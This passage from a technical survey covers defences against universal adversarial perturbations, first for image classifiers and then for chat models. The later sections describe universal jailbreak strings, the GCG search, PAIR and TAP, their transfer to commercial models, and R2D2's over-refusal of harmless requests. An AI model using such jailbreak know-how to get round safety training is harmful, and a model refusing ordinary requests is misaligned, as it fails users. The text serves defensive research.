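A defender who can't or doesn't want to change the classifier can clean each image first. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, do this with a perturbation rectifying network, a small network that takes an image and returns a corrected one. They put it in front of the classifier, keep the classifier's weights fixed, and train the rectifier so that the classifier gives a perturbed image the same label as the clean original.

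Running the rectifier on unaltered images can lower accuracy by one or two percent, so a separate detector decides whether to use the corrected version. The detector computes the difference between the rectifier's input and output, splits it into wave patterns of different frequencies, and uses these to classify the image as unaltered or altered.

Akhtar and colleagues used the DeepFool-based attack to compute 20 training perturbations for each network and type of size limit. They expanded each set to 250 by taking random steps in the directions of the originals. The training set had 200,000 image crops, about half of them altered. They tested the defence on new images with five new perturbations from the same attack.

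Their main result is a defence rate of up to 97.5%. This rate is the accuracy on a test set with about half the images altered, divided by the accuracy on clean images, so an undefended network also gets a high score. Undefended CaffeNet scores 59.6%, although the attack lowers its accuracy from 56.4% to 10.9%. If a defence doesn't affect accuracy on clean images, a score of 97.5% means accuracy on altered images is 95% of clean accuracy.

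The rectifier works much worse on perturbations from other attacks. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports that it performed very poorly against perturbations computed by a different method, and that several simple transformations of the input worked better. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2019) later reported that on CaffeNet the rectifier scored 66.0% against perturbations from a generator, slightly below the undefended network's 67.0%.

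The rectifier, trained with ε = 10, also did worse against larger perturbations. Its score on CaffeNet fell from 93.6% at ε = 10 to 60.3% at ε = 15. The same overfitting limited earlier defences with precomputed sets of perturbations, but in those the classifier overfitted instead of the rectifier.

### Cleaning the features

Selective feature regeneration applies the correction inside the network. A convolutional layer consists of filters, each of which computes weighted sums of small regions of its input. If each input value changes by at most ε, a filter's output can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. With ε = 10, the output of a filter with weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3 can change by up to 10. If the weights were a tenth as large, the output could change by only up to 1.

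Borkar and colleagues use this sum to rank filters by how vulnerable they are. To check the ranking, they removed the effect of a perturbation from the most vulnerable half of the first layer's filters. This raised CaffeNet's accuracy from 10% to 56%, close to its clean accuracy of 58%. They could remove the effect only because they had the clean images.

A real defence has to estimate the clean features from the altered ones. One defence does this by inserting a small trainable network, called a regeneration unit, into each of up to six layers. Each unit corrects the most vulnerable half of its layer's filter outputs and leaves the rest unchanged. The original network's weights stay fixed.

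They trained the units for four epochs on ImageNet with 2,000 synthetic perturbations, which they made from only 25 real ones. Each synthetic perturbation starts at zero and repeatedly moves a random fraction α of the way towards a randomly chosen real one:

$$v \leftarrow \alpha\,v_{real} + (1 - \alpha)\,v$$

This is a weighted average of perturbations within the size limit, so the result also stays within the limit.

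On ResNet-152, the defence raised accuracy under attack from 27.0% to 76.1%, compared with 79% on clean images. The units were trained only on perturbations from the DeepFool-based attack, but they also worked against six other universal attacks. Accuracy on an equal mix of clean and altered images ranged from 84.0% to 97.6% of clean accuracy.

Sun and colleagues got a less favourable result for selective feature regeneration against targeted attacks. It reduced attack success to 1.1%, lower than with Democratic Training, but accuracy under attack was only 46.8%. They also found that computing one training perturbation took over 40 minutes, so computing 25 would take more than 16 hours.

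### Attackers who know about the added component

A rectifier and a classifier together form one larger network, so an attacker who has the weights of both can compute gradients through it and search for a universal perturbation as before.

Akhtar and colleagues concede in a footnote that the combined network can be vulnerable to stronger attacks if the rectifier isn't secret. They say that the defender can keep it secret, and that their detector finds stronger perturbations more easily. But secrecy doesn't help against an attacker with full access to the model, and the footnote includes no test of an attack that also tries to fool the detector.

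Borkar and colleagues tested attackers with full access, using the DeepFool-based attack on CaffeNet. The fooling rate was 90% with no defence and 87% with the rectifier, which gave almost no protection. With selective feature regeneration, the fooling rate never rose above 42%, even after 600 passes of the attack. But the regeneration units had first received extra training on perturbations computed against them, so adversarial training accounts for part of the improvement.

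They also attacked ResNet-152 with stochastic PGD. Feature regeneration kept 73.1% accuracy, compared with 63.5% for PGD adversarial training. Their comparison lists shared adversarial training at 72.7%, but they took that number from Mummadi and colleagues' paper, whose ImageNet experiments used a different network and only 200 classes.

### Proving robustness with intervals

The results of all these tests depend on how strong the attack is, whereas a certificate holds for every allowed perturbation. A small example shows how interval bounds provide such a certificate and where they lose precision.

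Suppose a network takes two pixels, a and b, and computes two scores, r = a + b for the true label and w = max(0, a − b) for the wrong one. An image with a = 5 and b = 3 gets scores of 8 and 2, so the network classifies it correctly. If a perturbation can change each pixel by at most ε = 1, a stays between 4 and 6 and b between 2 and 4. Then r is at least 6 and w is at most 4, which proves that the answer stays correct.

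| ε | Range of r | Range of w | Smallest r − w from the intervals | True smallest r − w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 10 | 0 to 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 to 12 | 0 to 6 | −2 | 2 |

At ε = 2 the proof fails, although the network is still robust. The intervals combine the lowest r with the highest w, which no single image can have, because r = 4 requires a = 3 and w = 6 requires a = 7.

Certified training makes the intervals part of the loss, so that the network learns weights for which the proof works. It computes the cross-entropy for the worst combination of scores:

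$$L_{int} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{\,\overline{o}_i - \underline{o}_y}\Big)$$

where o̲_y is the lowest possible score of the true label y and ō_i is the highest possible score of another label i. In the example, the loss is 0.13 for ε = 1 and 2.13 for ε = 2. Because the intervals exaggerate what an attacker can do, training on the full range of perturbations lowers clean accuracy considerably.

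### Why separate certificates are too pessimistic

Certifying each image separately, like per-input adversarial training, guards against a stronger attacker than a universal one.

In the earlier example with four images and two labels, u fools the network on A and B, and v fools it on C and D. Even a perfect method can't certify any image separately, because each has a perturbation that fools it. But a universal attacker can cause only two errors, so the universal accuracy is 50%.

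A verifier for universal perturbations has to consider several images together. Xu and Singh use groups of five, because a joint proof for the whole dataset is infeasible. For each group, they compute a lower bound on the number of images that stay correctly labelled under any common perturbation, and then average over the groups. They prove that this average never exceeds the true universal accuracy, but it can be much lower. With groups of two in the example, grouping the images as AB and CD gives 0%, while grouping them as AC and BD gives the correct 50%.

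### Training on other images' perturbations

Xu and Singh apply the same idea to training with CITRUS, which they describe as the first certified training method for universal perturbations. A perturbation that fools the network on only one image is little use to a universal attacker, so CITRUS concentrates on those that fool it on at least two. Finding all of these exactly would take too much computation. The trainer therefore borrows perturbations from the other images in the batch:

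1. For each image, the trainer runs 20 steps of PGD to find a damaging perturbation.
2. The trainer adds each image's perturbation to every *other* image in the batch and computes interval bounds for a small range of perturbations around it.
3. The trainer adds up the resulting interval losses and updates the weights.

In the example, if a batch contains A and B, PGD can find u for both, and the network trains on A with B's perturbation. If the batch contains A and C, A gets v, which doesn't harm it. Shared weaknesses therefore produce a high loss, while training mostly ignores weaknesses that only one image has.

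Leaving out each image's own perturbation keeps clean accuracy much higher. When Xu and Singh included it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, clean accuracy fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, while certified accuracy rose only from 39.88% to 40.06%.

The small ranges don't cover every allowed perturbation, so the training doesn't guarantee robustness. Xu and Singh get the certificates by running a separate verifier on the trained network.

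They compared CITRUS with three earlier certified training methods, all designed for per-input perturbations. The next table gives the earlier methods' best clean accuracy and best certified accuracy, which may come from different methods. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and ε | Best earlier clean | CITRUS clean | Best earlier certified | CITRUS certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.23% | 99.27% | 98.65% | 98.41% |
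| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.75% | 99.04% | 95.37% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.76% | 83.45% | 66.62% | 66.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.82% | 63.12% | 41.57% | 39.88% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 28.98% | 35.62% | 24.71% | 26.27% |

CITRUS has the highest clean accuracy in every row and the highest certified accuracy in three of the five. Its largest gain in clean accuracy, 10.3 points, is on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where its certified accuracy is 1.7 points below that of the best earlier method. The gains at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet are smaller but don't involve this trade-off.

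Training takes longer because each image needs interval bounds for the perturbation of every other image in its batch. A batch of five needs 20 sets of bounds, and a batch of ten needs 90. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, CITRUS took almost 20 hours on one graphics card, compared with about four for SABR, the earlier method with the highest certified accuracy in that setting. Verifying the network on the test set took about 11 more hours.

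In the same CIFAR-10 setting, universal adversarial training with one perturbation per class had 94.91% clean accuracy, although its certified accuracy was only 1.51%. (In their introduction, Xu and Singh give CITRUS's certified accuracy in this comparison as 35.62%, but that is its clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. Their results table has 39.88%.)

The universal accuracy of the CITRUS network can't exceed its clean accuracy of 63.12%. If the attacks on class-wise networks are anywhere near the worst case, those networks are far more accurate under attack than the CITRUS network could be. CITRUS makes sense only for a user who values the guarantee enough to accept errors on more than a third of clean images.

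The perturbations it covers are also small. On Tiny ImageNet, the certificates apply at ε = 1/255, whereas Metzen and colleagues attacked networks on the same dataset at 20/255.

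## Can universal perturbations make per-input training cheaper?

Perturbations shared by many inputs can also speed up training against per-input attacks, because they give a short attack a better starting point. On CIFAR-10, one-step training that starts each attack from a single universal perturbation produces a model about as robust to per-input attacks as multi-step PGD training does, and is about 3.6 times as fast. However, an extra term in the training loss probably accounts for much of that robustness. The main tests of these methods use per-input attacks, so they give only indirect evidence about robustness to universal ones.

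### Reusing the backward pass

"Free" adversarial training computes the gradients for the weights and the perturbations in the same backward pass. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) extended the simultaneous update of universal adversarial training to per-input attacks by giving each image in a batch its own perturbation.

One backward pass allows only one attack step, so the trainer uses each batch m times in a row:

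1. The trainer runs the images, with their current perturbations, through the network and computes both gradients.
2. The trainer updates the weights to lower the loss, moves each perturbation by a step of size ε to raise it, and clips the result to the limit.
3. After m repeats, the trainer moves on to the next batch, whose images start from the perturbations left over from the last one.

The trainer also divides the number of epochs by m, so the total number of updates stays the same. With m = 8, 200 epochs become 25 passes through the data with eight updates per batch. The next table gives results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8.

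| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training produces models about as robust as those from seven-step PGD training, in a seventh of the time. On ImageNet, training took about two days on four graphics processors, and the model kept 43% accuracy under PGD attack at ε = 2. At ε = 4, however, two-step PGD training kept 36.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 31.8% for free training, but took 3.5 times as long.

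The images in a new batch are unrelated to those in the last one. A perturbation left over from the last batch can therefore be a better starting point than noise only if it also works on other images, which would make it partly universal.

### One-step training and its sudden collapse

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, doubted that perturbations left over from one batch were useful starting points for the next. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a single FGSM step of size ε = 8 from three different starts. Accuracy under PGD was 0.0% when the step started from zero, 42.4% from the previous batch's perturbations, and 44.0% from random noise. Since noise did at least as well, the leftover perturbations probably helped only because they weren't zero.

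One-step training takes two forward-backward passes per update, compared with one for free training, but it needs far fewer epochs. With a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, Wong and colleagues reached 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes. Free training and seven-step PGD training each took about 17 minutes with the same schedule and arithmetic changes.

In catastrophic overfitting, a network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse around epoch 23, when accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

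Both can happen at once. Suppose that along the direction of FGSM's step, an image's loss is 0.2 with no perturbation, 2.5 with a perturbation of size 4, and 0.1 with one of size 8. FGSM jumps to size 8, where the loss is low, so training has almost nothing to correct. An attack with smaller steps finds the high loss at size 4.

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear within the limit, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the loss becomes highly nonlinear when the collapse occurs. They argue that random starts help mainly by making the final perturbation shorter, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate. With ε = 8 and a step of 10, a random start gives perturbations with a typical entry of about 7. When they stopped both training runs early, plain FGSM with a step of 7 worked about as well, with 45.4% accuracy under PGD compared with 45.6% for the random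 start.

One-step training with a random start also fails on larger perturbations. In tests on CIFAR-10, a random start raised the largest ε at which one-step training worked from 6 to 9, but at ε = 10 accuracy under PGD was again 0%. Free training also collapsed at larger ε.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (*SORA*, 2026) instead attribute the collapse to a lack of variety in the size and direction of the perturbations. They found that a collapsed network can resist FGSM at some sizes and fail at smaller ones, as in the example. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had argued that variety is not crucial, because ten-step PGD training worked just as well when every perturbation entry was exactly −ε or ε. But ten steps can find harmful perturbations that one step overshoots, so variety could still help one-step training.

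SORA keeps the random start but draws a random step size for each pixel value, and it reduces the maximum step size when the gradients before and after the step disagree. Training computes both gradients anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented collapse across datasets and architectures with a single set of settings. If so, one-step training can be reliable without stored perturbations.

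### Starting from earlier perturbations

An initial perturbation that is already adversarial can replace an earlier attack step. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that two-step PGD training didn't collapse in 110 epochs, while one-step training collapsed at epoch 20 with zero initialization and at epoch 74 with random initialization. Two-step PGD amounts to FGSM started from the result of another attack step, but that first step requires an extra forward and backward pass, so the researchers replaced it with perturbations saved from earlier in training.

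They tried three starts: the perturbations from the previous batch, the same image's perturbation from the previous epoch, and a version of the latter with momentum. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes an earlier method that also reuses perturbations across epochs. For the momentum version, the stored start δ and momentum v change as follows, where g is the sign of the newest gradient and μ = 0.3:

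$$v \leftarrow \mu v + g, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big[\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(v)\big]$$

Jia and colleagues also added a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs f at the start and at the end of the attack step:

$$10\,\big\|f(x + \delta_{end}) - f(x + \delta_{start})\big\|_2^2$$

This regulariser makes the network smoother between the two points, so a single step is less likely to jump over a region of high loss. It raised training time on CIFAR-10 from 51 to 73 minutes, still much less than the 265 minutes for multi-step PGD training.

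The next table shows accuracy at ε = 8 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four per-input attacks. Each entry gives the accuracy of the best network saved during training, followed by that of the final network.

| Start | Without regulariser | With regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 37.1% / 0.0% | 46.8% / 46.8% |
| Previous batch | 43.3% / 42.1% | 47.5% / 47.2% |
| Previous epoch | 43.4% / 42.8% | 47.9% / 46.8% |
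| Previous epochs with momentum | 44.0% / 43.3% | 49.0% / 49.0% |

All three stored starts prevented the collapse without the regulariser, but the regulariser also prevented it with a random start. With the regulariser, the best stored start added only about two points over a random one. Multi-step PGD training reached 48.7%.

Even the advantage of momentum is doubtful. Each entry of g is −1 or 1, and with μ = 0.3 the older gradients can change it by at most 0.43. The sign of v is therefore the sign of the newest gradient, except where that gradient is exactly zero, so the formulas for the last two rows give the same start. The difference between their results probably comes from chance or from details of the code that the formulas leave out.

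Memory is the main limitation. Storing a separate perturbation for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images takes about 600 megabytes at four bytes per number. Doing the same for ImageNet's more than a million images would take over 600 gigabytes.

Jia and colleagues therefore used only the previous batch's perturbations on ImageNet. At ε = 8, training took 64 hours and the model kept 14.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Free training took 128 hours and kept 12.9%. One-step training from random noise took only 45 hours, but its accuracy fell to 0.0%.

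### Starting from a universal perturbation

Pan, Li and Yao (2024) pointed out in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* that a perturbation saved for one image is already universal in a limited sense. Training usually crops, shifts or flips each image differently in every epoch, so the saved perturbation has to work on many versions of the image. In their test, ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations lost much of their effect on altered versions, while the saved ones worked about equally well on the original and altered versions.

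They then let different images share a starting perturbation. The simplest version stores one universal perturbation for the whole dataset, and another stores one per class. A third stores a fixed number of perturbations, and a small additional network chooses among them based on the image's features. All three update the stored perturbations with the momentum rule above and use the same regulariser.

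| Start | Perturbations stored for CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per image | 50,000 | 49.0% | 26.5% | 17.6% |
| Single universal | 1 | 48.7% | 26.5% | 18.1% |
| One per class | 10 | 48.8% | 26.5% | 18.3% |
| Chosen by features | 50 | 49.2% | 26.6% | 18.6% |
| Multi-step PGD training | 0 | 48.7% | 25.5% | 16.0% |

The percentages are accuracies under AutoAttack for the best network saved during training. On CIFAR-10, starting from a single universal perturbation came within half a percentage point of using a separate start for each image, with 1/50,000 of the memory. Clean accuracy was about 79.3% for both, but multi-step PGD training reached 82.3%.

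Pan and colleagues give only relative training times because they used different hardware from the earlier experiments. Training from a single shared start or one start per class takes as much computation as training from one start per image, and is about 3.6 times as fast as multi-step PGD training. Choosing a start by features needs one more forward pass.

The gains on Tiny ImageNet may not come from the starts. The results for one start per image are identical to those Jia and colleagues published, so Pan and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the method. Pan and colleagues also used a running average of the weights for their own networks, which can improve robustness. In a later version of their method, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge*, found that plain weight averaging helped fast training only a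 little, but the gains here are at most one point, so even a small effect could explain them.

The comparison also doesn't include a random start with the same regulariser and weight averaging. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, a random start with the regulariser reached 46.8% on CIFAR-10, so a universal start may add two points or less. The memory savings are much clearer than any gain in robustness.

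### A generator trained in advance

The Universal Adversarial Augmenter moves the attack out of the main network's training run. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train a generator once, freeze it, and use it to alter the main network's training images. The generator is universal, but it produces a different perturbation for each image, in one forward pass.

The generator trains against a classifier with random, untrained weights, which are replaced at the start of each of ten epochs to keep the generator from exploiting one particular set. But a classifier with random weights has learned nothing about the classes, so patterns that raise its loss may not fool a trained one.

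The strongest version combines the generator with two other ways of altering images, RandomErasing and AugMix, and with soft labels, which assign a small probability to the wrong classes. The faster version combines the generator with RandAugment. The next table compares both versions with PGD training on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% | 10 h 43 min |
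| Generator, strongest version | 92.3% | 54.6% | 48.8% | 6 h 59 min |
| Generator, faster version | 91.4% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 2 h 2 min |

Wang and colleagues claim the best robustness among defences based on data augmentation, which alter the training images without attacking the network being trained. This is a narrower claim than beating adversarial training. The generator alone reached only 25.1% accuracy under PGD, but adding it to RandomErasing and AugMix raised accuracy from 33.6% to about 50%.

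The attacks in these tests were probably weak. PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM at the same limit, yet the PGD-trained network was 19 points more accurate under PGD than under FGSM. On CIFAR-100, the generator-trained network was also more accurate under PGD (30.5%) than under FGSM (19.5%). Without results under AutoAttack or a similarly strong attack, it is hard to compare the reported robustness with that of the one-step methods.

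### What follows for universal attacks

Robustness to per-input attacks also limits the damage from universal ones. If AutoAttack is close to the worst per-input attack, the network that Pan and colleagues trained from a single universal start would keep at least about 49% accuracy under any universal perturbation with ε = 8. Its accuracy under the worst such perturbation can't exceed its clean accuracy of 79%.

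The true value is probably near the top of that range, because the PGD-trained network in Shafahi and colleagues' earlier experiments was almost as accurate under a universal attack as on clean images. Starting every attack from a universal perturbation might help further, because the regulariser also trains the network on images altered by that perturbation alone.

A network that collapses under per-input attacks can still have some robustness to universal ones. In the same earlier experiments, the FGSM-trained network failed completely under per-input PGD but classified about half the images correctly under a universal attack.

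The loss of clean accuracy is a serious disadvantage for a defender who faces only universal perturbations. Universal adversarial training kept about 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its authors' universal attack. Even if a stronger attack lowered that accuracy by 12 points, it would still exceed the 79% maximum of the network trained from a universal start. The results at ε = 8 also may not hold for larger universal perturbations or universal patches.

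## Do these methods carry over to language and vision-language models?

Two of the ideas carry over. Researchers have trained a language model against a pool of attack strings that stay in use from one weight update to the next, and they have trained vision-language models against perturbations that are each computed for many inputs at once. A short search for work up to 2026 found nobody who had applied meta adversarial training to either kind of model. Most current methods attack each request separately, and they attack inside the model because searching for damaging text takes far too long.

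### One string or one image for many requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model complies anyway. A universal attack on a language model is one string that makes the model comply when added to many harmful requests. A vision-language model also takes images, so an attacker can instead use one image, or one small change to images, that works with many prompts or pictures. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), universal attacks are those reusable across prompts, tasks or inputs, and they are a greater threat than attacks made for a single request because attackers can reuse them with little extra work.

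*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) measured how well universal strings work on a benchmark of harmful requests. On Zephyr 7B, an open model without safety training, a separate string for each request succeeded 69.5% of the time, and a single string for many requests 62.5%. Universal strings also transfer between models. Strings computed on four open models worked on 22.0% of requests to one version of GPT-4, but only 2.7% of requests to Claude 2, whose service includes extra filters.

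On Orca 2 7B, the transferred strings succeeded 60.1% of the time, while strings found separately for each request succeeded only 46.0% of the time. One string for all requests can never do better than the best string for each, so the separate searches must have missed many strings that work. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence of robustness here too.

Some strings are much more universal than others. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that the most universal ones dominate the model's internal processing of the request, much as universal perturbations act as dominant features in image classifiers. Countering this effect at least halved the attacks' success, with little loss of the model's usefulness.

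### Why searching over text is slow

An attacker can change a pixel slightly in the direction of its gradient, but can't change text in such small steps. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and swapping one token for another is a large change. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so the attacker has to run the model on many candidate strings to see which ones help. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, which is too many to test them all.

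Mazeika and colleagues used GCG, an automated search for strings to add to a request. It took 20 minutes to produce one string for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 graphics processor. A universal string takes longer because the attacker must try each candidate on many requests. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still gives the computation this search requires as the reason training on real attack prompts is inefficient.

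### A pool of attack strings

To avoid starting every search from scratch, Mazeika and colleagues adopted the idea behind "free" adversarial training and kept the attacks between updates. Their method, R2D2, stores 180 strings. Each belongs to one harmful request and has a target, which is the start of the answer the attacker wants. Every weight update has three steps:

1. The trainer draws eight strings at random and improves each with five GCG steps against the current weights.
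2. The trainer updates the weights to make the model refuse these eight attacks and still answer ordinary requests well.
3. The trainer puts the improved strings back in the pool.

Every 50 updates, the trainer also resets 20% of the pool to keep it varied. For an attacked request x with target t, the loss is

$$L = -\ln p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x) \;-\; \ln\big(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x)\big) \;+\; L_{useful}$$

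The first term rewards a fixed refusal, the second penalises the attacker's target, and the third is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations.

The training run had 500 updates and took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU hours. It used 4,000 improved strings, which would have taken about 1,300 GPU hours to compute from scratch at 20 minutes each.

R2D2 resembles meta adversarial training in that both improve a few stored attacks by five steps before each model update. But a meta-patch is applied to a new image each time, and the meta-learning update moves it only a quarter of the way towards the result, so it gradually collects changes that work on many images. R2D2 instead replaces each string with the improved version and always uses it against the same request, so nothing in the procedure makes the string universal. Among the image methods, R2D2 is closest to that of Jia and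 colleagues, which stores one starting perturbation per training image.

### What the pool protects against

The next table gives the success rates of five attacks. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to reword the request. The human-written templates are fixed texts that the attacker can insert any request into.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one string per request | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
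| GCG, one string for many requests | 62.5% | 4.9% | 21.2% |
| Human-written templates | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 resists universal strings even though it was never trained on them, just as per-input training protects image classifiers against universal perturbations. It also resists the templates, which are another kind of universal attack. Its protection is weaker for requests that refer to an accompanying text, where a single GCG string succeeded 18.3% of the time, compared with 0.5% for plain requests.

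Attacks that reword a request succeed against R2D2 about half the time or more. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models may need training against several different kinds of attack to be generally robust. Llama 2 Chat, which its developers trained against attacks written by people, resists PAIR and TAP far better than R2D2 does, but it resists GCG less well.

The comparison with Zephyr probably overstates the benefit of the pool, because Zephyr's developers never trained it to refuse. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that extra refusal training without any attack reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 19.7% to 3.9%. Some of R2D2's improvement may likewise come from learning to refuse.

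R2D2 also became much less useful, though its MT-Bench score hardly showed it. Mazeika and colleagues report a score of 6.0 on this test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for a similar model, Mistral 7B Instruct. But Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that R2D2 refused even "Tell me a story". It answered this request, and harmful ones too, when they were phrased as polite questions. The model had apparently learned to refuse commands, the form most of the harmful training requests take. *MixAT* (2025) reports that R2D2 answered only 33.6% of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones, while Zephyr answered 98.8%.

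### Training on embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search over text by attacking embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts tokens. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. The attack adds a perturbation δᵢ to the embedding of each token vᵢ in the request:

$$E(v_i) + \delta_i, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

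The attacks used ten steps, with ε set to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding size. The main method, CAT, then updates the weights with much the same three-part loss as R2D2. A variant called CAPO needs no separate set of harmless conversations, and training it with one attack step gave about the same robustness as ten, with a slightly worse effect on usefulness.

These are per-input perturbations, since each request gets its own. They usually match no real text, so it isn't obvious that resisting them helps against attacks that someone could type. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, but their p-value (0.0075) implies that they calculated it from only about four models. Better evidence is that Gemma, a small open model, gained no robustness from the same fine-tuning without the attack.

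How much cheaper the method is depends on what one counts. In the next table, passes are forward and backward passes counted separately.

| Measure | R2D2 | Embedding training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per attacked example | 2,570 | 20 | 129 |
| Time per update on one A100 | 1,568 s | 3.2 s | 490 |
| Passes in the whole run | 166 million | 0.55 million (CAPO) | 299 |
| Estimated price of training on Zephyr 7B | $192 | $20 (CAT) | 10 |

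The first three rows come from Xhonneux and colleagues. Their total for R2D2 assumes 2,000 updates, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would make the ratio about 75. The prices come from *MixAT*, where a CAT update took about 32 seconds on two A100s, compared with 3.2 seconds in the table. The saving is therefore real, but probably much smaller in practice than the pass counts suggest.

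### Training on hidden activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the model, to the activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the activations at four layers, with a separate limit on the perturbation's size at each. They combined this with embedding training on Llama 2 and used about 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

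On Llama 3, adding both kinds of perturbation to refusal training lowered GCG's success rate from 3.9% to 0.9% and PAIR's from 14.3% to 3.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues could still find working attacks by hand.

The closest counterpart to a universal perturbation in this line of work is the removal of a "refusal feature". Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, argue that different attacks all work by suppressing the same direction in the model's activations. They suppress that direction during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. Because they use the same direction for every request, they don't need to search for a separate attack on each one. They report better robustness on three models with much less computation than earlier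 methods. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) removes the feature more selectively to reduce the effect on other behaviour.

Training a model against perturbations to its activations can give it a new weakness of the same kind. Abbas and Petrova (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested Llama 2 7B after latent adversarial training. It resisted attacks that used refusal directions from other models, but was more vulnerable to attacks using its own direction than models trained with embedding attacks or ordinary safety training were to attacks using theirs. Image defences can likewise block old universal perturbations but fail against new ones.

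### Attacks outside the training set

*MixAT* compares these methods on the same 40 harmful requests and introduces one that combines two attacks. It rewords half of the training requests persuasively, then perturbs the embeddings of all of them. A second version also trains on some GCG strings. The next table shows the results for Zephyr 7B. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one of the tested attacks succeeded. The last column is the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered.

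| Training | Templates | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 45.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 5.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Latent | 80.0% | 45.0% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| MixAT | 5.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

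At least one attack succeeded on most requests against models trained with R2D2, CAT or latent training. Against the basic version of MixAT, at least one succeeded on only 15.0% of requests, even though this version trained on none of the three attacks listed. PAIR never succeeded against it, but GCG succeeded more often than it did against R2D2 or CAT. Adding GCG strings to training reduces this weakness but raises the cost from $11 to $80.

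The numbers are rough, because each request counts for 2.5 percentage points and results vary between studies. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on 48.0% of requests in Mazeika and colleagues' tests, 40% in Xhonneux and colleagues' and 7.5% here. Latent training may also be better than it looks in the table. The *MixAT* team had trouble tuning it, and their Llama 3 version failed on 67.5% of requests, compared with 40.0% for the one released by the method's developers.

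*MixAT* uses "universal robustness" to mean robustness to all attacks, and calls the "any attack" figure a proxy for it. In the terms used for images, this figure is closer to the adversarial risk, because the attacker may choose a different attack for each request. Only the templates directly test whether the same attack can be reused across requests.

MixAT also confirms a finding from image classifiers that attacks have to be updated as the model's weights change during training. Generating all the attacks in advance on the original model raised the "any attack" rate on Llama 3 from 25% to 52.5%.

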